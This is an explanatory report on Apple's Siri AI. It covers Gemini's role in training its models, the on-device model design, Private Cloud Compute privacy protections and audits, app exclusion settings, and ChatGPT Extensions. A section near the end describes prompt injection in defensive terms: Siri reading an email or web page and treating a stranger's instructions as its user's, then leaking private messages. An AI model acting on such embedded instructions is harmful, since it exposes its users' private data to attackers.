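A request to read a message aloud could stay on the phone, while a request to compare three hotel bookings and draft an email about them would be more likely to go to a server. These examples are only plausible, because Apple did not give exact rules for where requests are processed.

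### In what sense Siri is Gemini

Headlines have described the relationship between Apple's models and Google's Gemini in almost opposite ways. In January, the AI newsletter The Batch published *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. In June, MacDailyNews published *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

Craig Federighi told reporters that Apple used "none" of Google's assistant. He said Siri contained no code from the Gemini app, did not use the models Google deploys to its customers, and did not rely on Google Search for its general knowledge. His answer covered the product and how Apple runs it, but did not establish how Apple made the models.

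Subramanya said Apple had trained four of the models, all except Cloud Pro, on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models," meaning Google's most capable ones. Using a larger model's output to train a smaller one is called distillation. In the simplest version, developers collect the larger model's answers to many questions and train the smaller one to produce similar answers.

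Distillation works better if Apple can also see how Gemini reached each answer. Suppose an unfinished reply reads "The restaurant opens at," and Gemini gives "six" a 70% chance of coming next, "seven" 20% and "noon" 10%. The smaller model learns more from this example if it is trained on all three probabilities instead of just the word "six," because the probabilities also show that "seven" was reasonable.

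A day after Bloomberg's March report on the Siri app, The Information reported that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centers and could use it to make smaller models. Those models could learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers, according to 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes*. The Information's report relied on one unnamed person, who also said the process could be tricky because Apple's goals for Siri did not always match Gemini's strengths.

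Tests of Core Advanced also provide some evidence of Google's contribution. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, measured the model's behavior on a Mac without opening its files, because Apple's license forbids reverse engineering. He found that its tokenizer, the software that divides text into pieces for the model, has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models.

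A shared vocabulary would make it easier to compare the two companies' models token by token during distillation. However, anyone can download Gemma's tokenizer, so Apple could have adopted it for other reasons. The match is good evidence that Apple used Google's technology in designing the model, but it doesn't show how Apple trained it.

It is less clear whether Apple started any of its models from a copy of Gemini. The January statement's phrase "based on Google's Gemini models" could easily mean that it did. But in June Apple wrote that it had greatly expanded pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, on Google's AI chips (TPUs). That suggests Apple did much more than lightly modify an existing Gemini model. Apple also said all its models "shared a common initial foundation," but didn't say what that foundation was.

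Cloud Pro is the most likely of the five models to be a customized Gemini. Subramanya said its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models," but did not explain how Apple had made it. According to TechRadar, Apple showed reporters a diagram that marked every model as developed jointly with Google and most of the software above the models as Apple's own. Viticci guessed on MacStories that Cloud Pro was based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and AFM 3 Cloud on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but made clear that he was inferring this.

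Siri AI can therefore fairly be called "based on Google's Gemini models," as The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* still described it in late November 2026. Calling it Gemini with Apple's branding would be misleading, because Apple designed the assistant and most of the software around the models. But Google probably contributed more than Federighi's "none," taken alone, would suggest.

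### How a 20-billion-parameter model fits on a phone

Core Advanced has more than six times as many parameters as AFM 3 Core, but uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. Apple did this partly to save memory, which the model has to share with every other app.

Apple has not said how many bits each parameter takes up. Its previous on-device model used 2 bits per parameter, according to the company's 2025 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. If Core Advanced does the same, the full model needs 5 GB (20 billion parameters × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte). The active part needs only 0.25 GB for 1 billion parameters, or 1 GB for 4 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, a common size for uncompressed models, the full model would need 40 GB.

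Even 5 GB is a lot to keep in a phone's working memory all day, so Apple stores the full model in flash storage, which also holds photos and apps, and copies parts of it into working memory as needed. Flash has much more room but is much slower to read.

This would not work well with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token, which is a word or part of a word. That saves computation but not much memory, because all the experts have to be ready in case the next token uses different ones.

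If a phone could copy 2 GB a second from flash, replacing 0.5 GB of experts would take a quarter of a second. Doing this for every token would limit the phone to four tokens a second, even if computation took no time. Doing it every 32 tokens would add only about 0.008 seconds per token. These figures are invented, but they show why Apple wanted to change experts less often.

Core Advanced works roughly like this:

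1. The phone keeps a set of shared experts in working memory, since every request uses them.
2. A small part of the model reads the user's request and chooses additional experts that suit it.
3. The phone copies those experts from flash and combines them with the shared ones to form a much smaller model.
4. This smaller model starts writing the answer. From time to time, the model chooses experts again, and the phone loads any new ones it needs.

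Subramanya told reporters that the model chooses its parameters and "locks them in for the entire request." That seems to have been a simplification, because Apple's technical post says the model periodically chooses again. In Simon's tests, it did so about every 32 tokens, or every sentence or two.

### The research behind the design

Core Advanced builds on a method that Apple researchers and their colleagues had already tested. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network to read a prompt and predict which parts of a larger model would be most useful for it. The choice applied to the model's feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of its parameters. A standard layer of this kind computes:

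F(X) = σ(XW₁)W₂

Here X is a table of numbers representing the text, W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters, and σ is a fixed function applied to each intermediate result. Hou and colleagues added a mask, m, which is a list of ones and zeros:

F(X, m) = (σ(XW₁) ⊙ m)W₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the numbers in matching positions. Each zero in the mask cancels an intermediate result, so the device doesn't need to load the corresponding column of W₁ or row of W₂. In a toy layer with six intermediate results and the mask (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the device would need only a third of the parameters.

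The researchers trained the small network and the larger model together. They first divided ordinary text into chunks, and the network used each chunk to choose the parameters for predicting the next one. They then trained both on several million examples of instructions and answers.

In one experiment, researchers reduced a 9-billion-parameter model to 3 billion active parameters for each prompt. It scored about 8 percentage points higher on coding and 5 points higher on math than an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, even though the ordinary model had trained on almost twice as much text. The reduced model came close to the full model's scores and cut the wait for the first token by up to 57%.

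That is good evidence for the general idea, but the numbers may not apply to Siri. The 2025 version kept the same parameters for a whole answer, whereas Core Advanced chooses again during the answer. Core Advanced also activates a smaller share of its parameters, at most a fifth at once.

### What outside measurements found

Simon's measurements support much of Apple's description. He found that the Mac stored the experts in a 4.95 GB file in flash, close to the 5 GB estimate. Another 636 MiB of the model stayed loaded all the time. That is more than 0.25 GB, so some parts probably use more than 2 bits per parameter, or the figure includes other components.

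Shortly after a long request, Apple's model and the separate safety models that screen requests together occupied 2.0 GiB of memory. An open model of similar size, built in the usual way, needed about 15 GiB. On 20 math problems, Apple's model used about a third as much energy as the best open model Simon ran. He ran these tests on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory, so results on an iPhone might differ.

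The model did worse on its answers, finishing last of four in math. That matches Apple's advice to developers, cited by Simon, to avoid using the on-device model for basic math, code and logical reasoning. The weak result also helps explain why Apple still needs Cloud Pro. Core Advanced looks best suited to frequent tasks, such as dictation, that need a quick response but little reasoning.

### Apple's own evaluations

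Apple tested the new models mainly against its own older ones. Its in-house graders compared two models' answers to the same prompt, judging qualities such as truthfulness, presentation and how well each answer followed instructions. For dictation, they compared the new system with the previous one.

| Test | Preferred the new version | Preferred the old version | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
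| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

In the remaining cases, the graders presumably had no preference. If so, AFM 3 Core won about two-thirds of the text comparisons that had a winner and AFM 3 Cloud won 88%, so the improvement was much larger on servers. On the device, graders still preferred the old model's answer for almost a quarter of the prompts.

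Apple also asked people to rate the new Siri voice on a five-point scale. It scored 4.15, compared with 3.87 for the existing voice, and the gap was wider for conversational text (4.24 compared with 3.82). Core Advanced used only 1 billion active parameters in this test and the dictation test, so the voice and dictation features may not need its larger settings.

Apple reported that overall satisfaction was higher with Cloud Pro than with AFM 3 Cloud, by about 10% for text and 14% for understanding images. These are relative gains, and Apple did not give the underlying scores, so the 10% could mean a rise from 50 to 55 or from 80 to 88.

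These results are reasonable evidence that Apple's models improved, although Apple chose the tests and did not report how many prompts or graders it used. The results don't show how Siri compares with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because Apple did not include any of them. Apple tested versions from June and said it would keep improving them before the release.

Apple promised a technical report with updated evaluations and benchmarks "later this summer," but it appears not to have come out by early December 2026. Simon noted in late October that Apple had not published a model card (the developer's usual description of a model and its limits) for Core Advanced either. Apple has therefore still not published test results to support Subramanya's comparison of Cloud Pro with Google's best models.

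## What happens to personal data, and can Apple's promises be checked?

Apple's most capable Siri model runs on Google's servers, so a hard request can send text from someone's messages or emails to a data center Apple doesn't own. Apple promises that nobody there can read the text and that the server deletes it after answering. Apple (2026) also cited privacy and security as its reasons for keeping Siri AI off iPhones in the European Union.

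Outside researchers have been able to check a good part of the system that runs on Apple's own servers. They have had much less information for checking the part at Google, which Apple announced in June 2026.

### How a hard request leaves the phone

Siri sends hard requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request travels through PCC. It covers the system before Apple extended it to Google's servers, but the general approach seems to be the same. Jim Carroll, editor of a networking trade publication, lists anonymous sign-in and privacy relays among the protections Apple plans for the expanded system.

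Suppose a traveler asks Siri to compare three hotel bookings and draft an email about them, and the phone decides that this needs a server. The request would go roughly like this:

1. The phone finds the three booking emails and puts the relevant text into a prompt along with the request.
2. It attaches a one-time token, which proves that the phone may use PCC without revealing whose phone it is. The phone collects these tokens in batches, using a longer-lasting token that it got from Apple earlier.
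3. It checks the server's software before sending anything. The server provides a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and the phone compares this with a public log of the software Apple has released. This check is called attestation.
4. It encrypts the request for servers that pass the check and sends it through a relay that another company operates. The relay can see the phone's internet address but can't read the request.
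5. A gateway checks the one-time token. The server then decrypts the request, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
6. The server deletes the request. The traveler still has her copy of the conversation in the Siri app.

The tokens in step 2 use a blind signature, a mathematical method that lets Apple sign a token without seeing it. In a toy version, Apple publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a number, Apple raises it to the power of 7, divides by 33 and takes the remainder.

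The phone needs a signature on its token, which is 17. It picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 17 by 2³ to get 136, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. It sends Apple only the 4. Apple signs it by computing 4⁷ and returns the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. The phone divides 16 by its random number to get 8, a valid signature on 17. Anyone can confirm this with Apple's public numbers, 3 and 33, because 8³ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 17.

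When the phone later spends the token, Apple sees 17 and 8. It can tell the signature is genuine but can't connect these numbers to the 4 it signed earlier, because it never learned the random number. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

These measures hide who sent a request but not its contents. The server has to read the request to answer it, so if the booking emails contain the traveler's name, the server reads that too. Dittmar and colleagues point out that encryption can't make a server delete what it has read. Deletion depends on the server's software, so the check in step 3 is very important.

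Data can also leave the phone without going through PCC. In 2025 a researcher at the security company Lumia found that the older Siri sent data, including some from WhatsApp, to other Apple servers even when the request didn't require it, CyberScoop reported. In May 2026, before Siri AI, Apple was telling users that it stored some search queries and usage data, such as whether a message was sent, without linking the data to their Apple Account. Siri AI may handle such data differently, but PCC's protections apply only to requests that go through PCC.

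### The five requirements

Apple has five requirements for PCC, which Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes as unchanged by the move to Google's servers.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards |
| Enforceable guarantees | The hardware and software have to prevent misuse; a company rule against it is not enough |
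| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way to see users' data, even while fixing a fault |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't single out one person's requests |
| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can check that the servers run the published software and that it works as Apple promises |

Non-targetability means that nobody can target particular users "without attempting a broad compromise of the entire PCC system," according to a copy of Apple's security guide on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. Someone might still break into a server, but a broad attack would be harder to carry out and easier to notice. The relay helps by hiding the phone's address from Apple. Choosing servers at random also helps, because an attacker who controls one server can't steer a particular person's requests to it.

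People outside Apple can't observe the first four properties directly. They have to rely on the fifth, so it matters a great deal whether Apple has provided the software and tools for inspection.

### The move to Google's data centers

Until June 2026, PCC ran only on servers Apple built around its own chips. Apple had said the new Siri would use PCC, but in May Gurman noted that the company had been less specific about how it would host the system, according to The Next Web. At WWDC, Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centers. Apple's own PCC servers remain in use, InfoQ (2026) reported.

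The new servers run the model on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors and also use main processors from Intel and a security chip from Google called Titan. The NVIDIA and Intel parts support confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while a program is using it. Ordinary encryption protects data only in storage and in transit. Confidential computing should prevent the company that owns a machine from reading what a customer's program is doing on it.

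Apple does not consider this sufficient on its own. Someone with enough access to a machine may be able to work out secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes. Apple therefore says it applies its inspection and access rules to every layer of software, including the firmware that controls the hardware. It also describes three further protections:

- Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. It can add entries, but nobody can change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. This should make it harder for someone to tamper with a machine before it arrives or to slip in a different one.
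- For parts that could leak user data if an attacker compromised them, the software check relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is a component that the other checks assume is honest. If one vendor's chip falsely approved altered software, the other vendor's should still reject it.
- Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Google owns the machines, but if it changed the PCC software, iPhones should refuse to send requests to them.

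Apple also separates jobs within each server. For example, one process handles incoming network data, while a protected area with no outside inputs holds the encryption keys. The system regularly replaces the software that runs the model, so an attacker who took control of it should not keep that control for long.

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that the platform Google built with Apple meets rigorous security standards. Their description of the arrangement matches Apple's, but both companies have an interest in presenting it well.

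The design looks careful, and it probably makes casual snooping by Google's staff very difficult. But Apple now has to defend machines that are in another company's buildings and made from parts Apple did not design. The second root of trust reduces Apple's dependence on any one supplier, but it doesn't help if an attacker finds a flaw in software Apple has approved, because that software would still pass every check.

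### Whether the promised tools have arrived

In June, Apple said PCC on the Google system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections throughout the summer preview period." It also promised to publish all the software for inspection, provide public research tools, and give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. Apple said it would update the PCC Security Guide and release details of the research program later in the year.

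In July, InfoQ described the system as still in preview, with the updated guide yet to come. Apple released Siri AI in September. As of early December 2026, Apple does not appear to have announced that the full protections are in place or that the new guide and research tools are available. It still has a few weeks to publish the guide as promised, and it may have completed the protections without saying so.

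For comparison, Apple gave selected researchers and auditors early access to inspection tools within weeks of announcing the original PCC in 2024. It then opened the tools to everyone, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. They included a Virtual Research Environment, which lets people run PCC's server software on their own Mac.

Sullivan wrote in June that until Apple opened its arrangement with Google to similar inspection, people would largely have to take Apple's word that it was secure. That still seems fair, and people are now using the product.

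### What outside checks have found

The study by Dittmar and colleagues is the most detailed independent analysis of PCC so far. The researchers took apart the relevant software on a Mac and a research iPhone, watched how its components exchanged data, and altered the tokens to see what Apple's servers would accept. They also built a chat program to send questions to PCC, which Apple doesn't offer to the public.

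They confirmed that Apple's devices used the published PCC protocol. They also found that answers did not depend on earlier questions, as expected if the servers kept nothing. This is fairly weak evidence of deletion, though, because a server could save a request without letting it affect later answers.

The token system did not always work as Apple had described.

| Apple's design | What the researchers found |
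|---|---|
| A one-time token works once | The same token worked between two and five times |
| Servers check that a phone's one-time tokens came from its longer-lasting token | Servers accepted a mixture of tokens from two devices |
| Servers check the signature on the longer-lasting token | Servers accepted a token whose signature the researchers had erased |

These faults mostly weaken Apple's protection against people overusing a free service. They did not let the researchers read anyone's requests. A more important finding for privacy is that each one-time token came with an extra value that could link it to the device's longer-lasting token. Someone with all three could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request. Even if requests were linked, the tokens would not reveal the person's identity,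 although the text of the requests might.

Reading Apple's published source code would not have revealed that the signature check was missing, because the code included the check but the live servers apparently didn't use it. Apple publishes the finished server software but only part of its source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the software from source to confirm that the two match.

The researchers also found that some fairly simple tasks, such as summarizing an email on request, went to PCC without the device telling the user. They write that all of a user's emails go to PCC once Apple Intelligence is on, but this seems mistaken, because they also list Mail's automatic previews as running on the device.

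Their tests of the server model ended in early March 2026, three months before Apple announced the move to Google's data centers. They did not cover the ledger, the two roots of trust or the model that Siri AI now uses for hard requests.

Two other outside checks have the same limitation. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the system that sets up PCC servers, but Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers only the year to 30 April 2026. An outside researcher using Apple's own research environment found a flaw in the PCC server software and received $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The flaw, which Apple fixed, could have let an attacker with privileged network access obtain sensitive information, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026).

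That flaw shows that PCC's guarantees can fail, but it is also a good argument for inspection, because Apple gave outsiders the software, one of them found a serious problem, and Apple fixed it. Researchers need similar tools for the Google system before they can inspect it in the same way.

Almost no iPhone owner could do this kind of work. Florian Schaub, who studies usable privacy at the University of Michigan, told Sullivan that consumers "often lack the expertise to inspect code." He still welcomed Apple's openness because researchers and regulators can check its claims. Most people have to trust those experts, and can reasonably do so only for the parts the experts have been able to examine.

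### Limiting what Siri can read

Users can reduce their dependence on PCC by keeping some apps away from Siri. When Apple released Siri AI in September, Siri could draw on content from a user's apps by default, and blocking one app took several switches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which published Klosowski's guide to the settings, found the controls confusing.

Even then, neither users nor developers could stop Siri from using what was on the screen, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). The only complete solution was to turn Siri AI off.

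The EFF was particularly worried about secure messaging apps such as Signal. These use end-to-end encryption, so only the people in a conversation can read it. But Siri works on the phone, where the messages are readable. If Siri uses a message to answer a hard request, the text may go to a server without the user or the sender knowing.

Apple added a much simpler control in iOS 27.2, released in late October. Users open Settings, choose Siri and then Excluded Apps, and add any app they want to keep private. Siri can't use content from those apps, even when that content is on the screen. EFF's *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (2026) welcomed this as one of the changes EFF had campaigned for.

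Someone who uses the setting to exclude Messages can no longer ask Siri to read or answer a text. The setting also doesn't apply to other people's phones. If a friend in the same Signal group hasn't excluded Signal, Siri on the friend's phone may still send part of the conversation to a server.

People who don't look for the setting may now be sharing more than before. The same update let Siri use voicemails, Safari history, photos attached to messages and the names of people invited to calendar events. Siri can also recall past conversations, which the September version apparently could not. Users have to exclude apps one by one, so Siri can still reach the ones they forget.

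The EFF also wants Apple to let people use only the AI features that run on the device, as Samsung has done with Galaxy AI. Apple doesn't offer this. An Apple product manager confirmed in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that organizations can turn off individual features but can't limit Apple Intelligence to on-device features.

An option to run Siri AI only on the device seems reasonable to ask for. Siri would do worse on hard requests with it turned on, but some lawyers, doctors and journalists might gladly accept that. At present, they can exclude their most sensitive apps or go back to Siri Classic, but they can't keep Siri AI and be sure it never uses a server.

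Google's controls on Android have different gaps. The EFF liked that people choose which apps to connect to Gemini, instead of having to exclude them. But it found that Gemini's notification access and screen access each applied to all apps or none, so turning on either one could expose Signal messages.

### Prompt injection

Even if PCC works perfectly, Siri could still send private information to the wrong person. Encryption and deletion protect data from the people who run the servers, but they don't stop an assistant from misusing the access its user has given it.

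The main worry is prompt injection, the risk that Siri treats a stranger's text as an instruction from its user. A language model receives the user's request and the material it needs to read as one stream of text. Developers can label the two parts and train the model to follow only the request, but the model still has to interpret both, and it sometimes follows instructions in the material. Ordinary programs mostly avoid this problem by keeping commands and data separate.

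The danger is greatest when an assistant has private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Programmer Simon Willison calls this the "lethal trifecta." A chatbot that only summarizes web pages might give a misleading summary, but it has no private emails to leak. Siri AI meets all three conditions because it can search a user's messages, reads emails that anyone may have sent, and can write to other people.

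In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, Willison (2025) had a hunch that this risk was one reason for the delay. Apple has not confirmed this, and the problems Bloomberg reported in early 2026 would have been enough to delay Siri anyway. But Willison identified the risk well before Siri AI existed. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told Sullivan that autonomous agents "significantly expand the attack surface for prompt injection," meaning they give attackers more places to try.

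Several of Apple's choices reduce the risk, whether or not Apple made them for that reason:

- Siri asks for confirmation before some actions, such as sending a message. This may be the most useful defense, because a person gets to see what is about to leave the phone. But people who approve dozens of routine messages may stop reading them closely.
- Excluded Apps reduces the amount of private data within Siri's reach, though only for people who use it.
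- Siri refuses to read web pages from links that users paste into a conversation. Apple made this instruction clearer in the second test version of iOS 27 without explaining why, according to KNTS, in *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly*. It keeps out some text from strangers, but Siri can still read a web page that is open on the screen.
- Until custom actions arrive in 2027, Siri can run only the kinds of action that Apple has defined. After that, more apps will have to get their confirmation settings right.

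None of these defenses depends on the model recognizing every false instruction, which is sensible because no AI company has found a way to make its models do that.

No confirmed case of prompt injection in Siri AI appears to have become public by early December 2026. The locked-screen bug that Apple disclosed in November was a different kind of flaw. The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring, but Siri AI has been out for less than three months, and researchers often don't describe a flaw until the company has fixed it.

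## Can other companies' assistants work through Siri?

As of early December 2026, ChatGPT appears to be the only outside assistant people can use inside Siri. On 26 March, Bloomberg described Extensions, a system for opening Siri to rivals such as Gemini and Claude. Apple built at least part of it, but did not mention it at WWDC and has apparently not switched it on for anyone except OpenAI.

### What Bloomberg reported on 26 March

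Siri has been able to pass requests to ChatGPT since iOS 18.2, released in December 2024. When Siri couldn't handle a question, it offered to send it to ChatGPT, and people could also ask for ChatGPT by name. Apple had said it wanted to add other providers, but 9to5Mac noted in March that it never had.

MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) gives a fairly full account of how Gurman expected Extensions to work:

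1. An AI company adds support for Extensions to its app.
2. The user installs the app from the App Store. Apple provides download links in the Settings app.
3. In the Siri section of Settings, the user chooses which services Siri may use.
4. The user can then send questions to those services from Siri, the Siri app and other Apple Intelligence features.

This would spare Apple from negotiating a separate technical arrangement with every chatbot maker. But Apple would probably still decide which chatbots can work through Siri. Gurman later reported that it had talked to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about granting them entitlements, the permissions an app needs to use a restricted feature.

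Gurman reported in May that Siri would use a different voice depending on which company's model was answering, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 will let you choose between Gemini, Claude, and more* (2026). In March, the explanation in Apple's test software referred to "agents" from installed apps, but in May it described a way to "access generative AI capabilities from installed apps on demand." The May wording sounds more modest, because a service can write text or make an image without being able to operate anything on the phone.

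### Gemini inside Siri, and other arrangements that sound alike

Google could be involved with Siri in two ways. It helped Apple build the models that Siri AI already uses, and those models answer as Siri. Extensions would instead send a question to the Gemini service itself, as Tom's Guide's *Beyond ChatGPT* pointed out. Someone who asks Siri to explain a tax rule today gets an answer from one of Apple's models, but with Extensions they could ask for Gemini's answer instead.

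Neither arrangement replaces Siri as the assistant that opens when the user holds the iPhone's side button. Apple has let users in Japan open another assistant this way since iOS 26.2, which it released in December 2025 as a new competition law for smartphones took effect there. The European Union also wants rival assistants to have more access to the iPhone.

| Arrangement | Who answers | Status in December 2026 |
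|---|---|---|
| Google helps Apple build Siri's models | Siri | Released |
| ChatGPT answers a question inside Siri | ChatGPT | Released |
| Claude or Gemini answers a question inside Siri | Claude or Gemini | Not released |
| Another assistant opens from the side button | That assistant | Available in Japan |

Apple also lets developers use Claude or Gemini in their own apps through a set of programming tools called the Foundation Models framework, which AppleMagazine's *Apple AFM 3 Powers New Siri AI With On-Device Intelligence* describes. A recipe app could use Claude to suggest ingredient substitutes, but this would not make Claude available in Siri.

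The custom app actions that Apple opened to developers in November are also different, because Siri remains the assistant and the app only carries out Siri's instructions. In principle, a chatbot maker could offer "ask a question" as one of these actions. Levytam reports that Apple will start accepting apps with these actions in spring 2027, so people might get a limited version of Extensions then, unless Apple's rules prevent it.

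### What Apple built but did not announce

Apple did not mention Extensions in the WWDC keynote or press releases. Two days later, Pritchard (2026) asked in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* what had happened to the feature.

The first test version of iOS 27 contained the underlying software. According to The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*, Gurman reported that Apple had built a settings panel and a special App Store section but had switched both off from its own servers. Apple may therefore be able to turn them on without a major software update.

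In September, a person who goes by "pdfu" found a mechanism called Model Delegation in Apple's private code. It lets Claude appear as a Siri extension the same way ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). This is good evidence that Apple designed Siri with other providers in mind, but much weaker evidence that Apple will release the feature, since it had already left it switched off once.

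Apple has not explained why it held Extensions back, but The Next Web suggested three reasons:

- Apple was telling European regulators that giving rivals access to Siri would put users' data at risk. Inviting rivals into Siri the same week would have undermined that argument.
- OpenAI was considering legal action against Apple, and Extensions would have reduced ChatGPT to one option among several.
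- Apple wanted to show that its own AI had finally arrived, and a menu of alternatives would have distracted from that.

According to Apple World Today (2026), Gurman thought there were four reasons, and the first he listed was the conflict with Apple's European campaign.

The European explanation seems the most convincing. The OpenAI explanation is weaker, because OpenAI reportedly did not object to Apple adding other chatbots, and Apple sued OpenAI in July anyway. Apple's wish to keep attention on Siri makes sense for June, but it explains less well why Extensions was still missing more than two months after Siri AI came out.

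### Switching from Siri to ChatGPT

The name Extensions did survive in Siri's settings. According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, someone with Siri AI sets up ChatGPT like this:

1. Open Settings and choose Siri, then Set Up Extensions.
2. Choose ChatGPT and turn on Use Extension.
3. Decide whether to sign in to a ChatGPT account. A free or paid account works, and so does no account at all.

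To switch in the Siri app, users press and hold the text field, tap "Ask…" and choose ChatGPT, as Mendes explained in June. They can also ask from elsewhere on the device, for example by saying "Ask ChatGPT to suggest a title for my presentation."

In the June test version, closing and reopening the app switched it back to Siri, even in a conversation that had been using ChatGPT. 9to5Mac found no way to make ChatGPT the default. It was unclear whether the switch back was deliberate or a bug.

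At that point, the app offered ChatGPT even to people who had turned the extension off. Apple seems to have changed this over the summer, because iGeeksBlog's *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app*, based on an August test version, tells readers who can't find ChatGPT to check that Use Extension is on.

In one respect, ChatGPT is less convenient to use through Siri AI than through the older Siri. People who don't use Siri AI can stop Siri from asking for confirmation before it sends a request to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's guide says Siri AI users can't turn this off and advises them to ask for ChatGPT explicitly. Someone who prefers ChatGPT for most questions would probably find it easier to open the ChatGPT app.

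### What ChatGPT can see and do

ChatGPT gets much less information than Siri does. If the tenant with the email about renewing her lease attaches the lease and asks ChatGPT whether the terms are unusual, OpenAI receives her question and the document. It also receives her time zone, country, device type, language and the feature she is using, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. Apple hides her IP address but shares her approximate location. Apple last updated that page in December 2025, before it announced Siri AI, but OpenAI's newer guide describes the same basic arrangement.

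ChatGPT can't search the rest of her phone through this connection. If her landlord promised in a text message not to raise the rent, Siri might find that message, but ChatGPT would see it only if she included it. Neither company describes a way for ChatGPT to use the app actions available to Siri. ChatGPT could draft a reply to the landlord, but she would have to send it herself or ask Siri to.

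What happens to the lease afterward depends on whether she has signed in.

| | Without a ChatGPT account | With a ChatGPT account |
|---|---|---|
| Storage by OpenAI | Not allowed, unless the law requires it | Allowed, depending on her settings |
| Use in training OpenAI's models | Not allowed | Allowed, depending on her settings |
| Saved in her ChatGPT history | No | Yes |
| Paid ChatGPT features | No | Yes, if she subscribes |

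The protections in the first column are only rules that OpenAI has to follow, so anyone who chooses ChatGPT gives up the technical protections of Private Cloud Compute, even if they never sign in.

Neither company's guidance covers whether ChatGPT receives the earlier messages when someone switches to it partway through a conversation with Siri. Those messages may contain details Siri found in the user's emails or texts, so until Apple explains this, starting a new conversation before switching seems safer for anything sensitive.

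### Why Apple might want rivals inside Siri

The simplest reason for Extensions is that many people already have a favorite chatbot, and they would be able to use it without leaving Siri. Extensions could also help make up for Siri's weaknesses. In Gurman's June test, Siri AI still couldn't handle advanced work such as research, programming and data analysis, which the leading chatbots can do.

Apple could also earn money from Extensions, because it takes a share of subscriptions that people buy through the App Store and Gurman expected Extensions to bring in more of them. Thurrott's *Now Apple Plans to Open Up Siri to Third-Party AI* called these commissions "garbage fees."

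Bloomberg described a broader aim of making the iPhone an AI platform. Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) presents the plan as part of Apple's attempt to recover from its poor position in AI. Even if Apple can't be sure of having the best model, it can still control where people choose one. A MacRumors reader thought this position was ideal because other companies would spend heavily competing with each other and Apple could benefit from whichever won.

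These reasons partly conflict. Fewer people will want an alternative if Siri's answers are good, but an easy way to switch could teach people to ignore Siri if its answers are poor. Apple may have wanted to see how well people liked Siri AI before taking that risk, though that is a guess.

### OpenAI's complaints about the deal

OpenAI's experience suggests that a place inside Siri may be worth less than it sounds. Apple had reportedly compared the opportunity to its multibillion-dollar deal with Google for search in Safari. OpenAI had expected billions of dollars a year in subscriptions, but the result "hasn't come close," according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026), which summarizes a report by Gurman.

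The full terms are not public, but Apple takes a cut when people subscribe to ChatGPT through the Settings app. Apple's usual commission is 30% in a subscription's first year. At that rate, OpenAI would keep $168 of the first year's payments on a $20 monthly plan. It would need about 6 million such subscribers to receive $1 billion, which is a lot to expect from a feature that many iPhone owners may not know about.

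OpenAI blamed Apple for the shortfall. It complained that users had to say or type "ChatGPT" to get its answers, that Siri showed less information than the ChatGPT app, and that Apple had barely advertised the feature. OpenAI had agreed to the deal without knowing exactly how Apple would present ChatGPT. An unnamed OpenAI executive told Bloomberg that Apple had asked the company to "take a leap of faith." By May, attempts to renegotiate had stalled and OpenAI was considering a letter accusing Apple of breach of contract.

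Some of this is probably fair, since an extra step puts people off. But ChatGPT already had its own popular app. The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership* reports that users overwhelmingly preferred it, and better placement in Siri might not have changed that. Extensions could also have helped OpenAI by showing ChatGPT in a menu.

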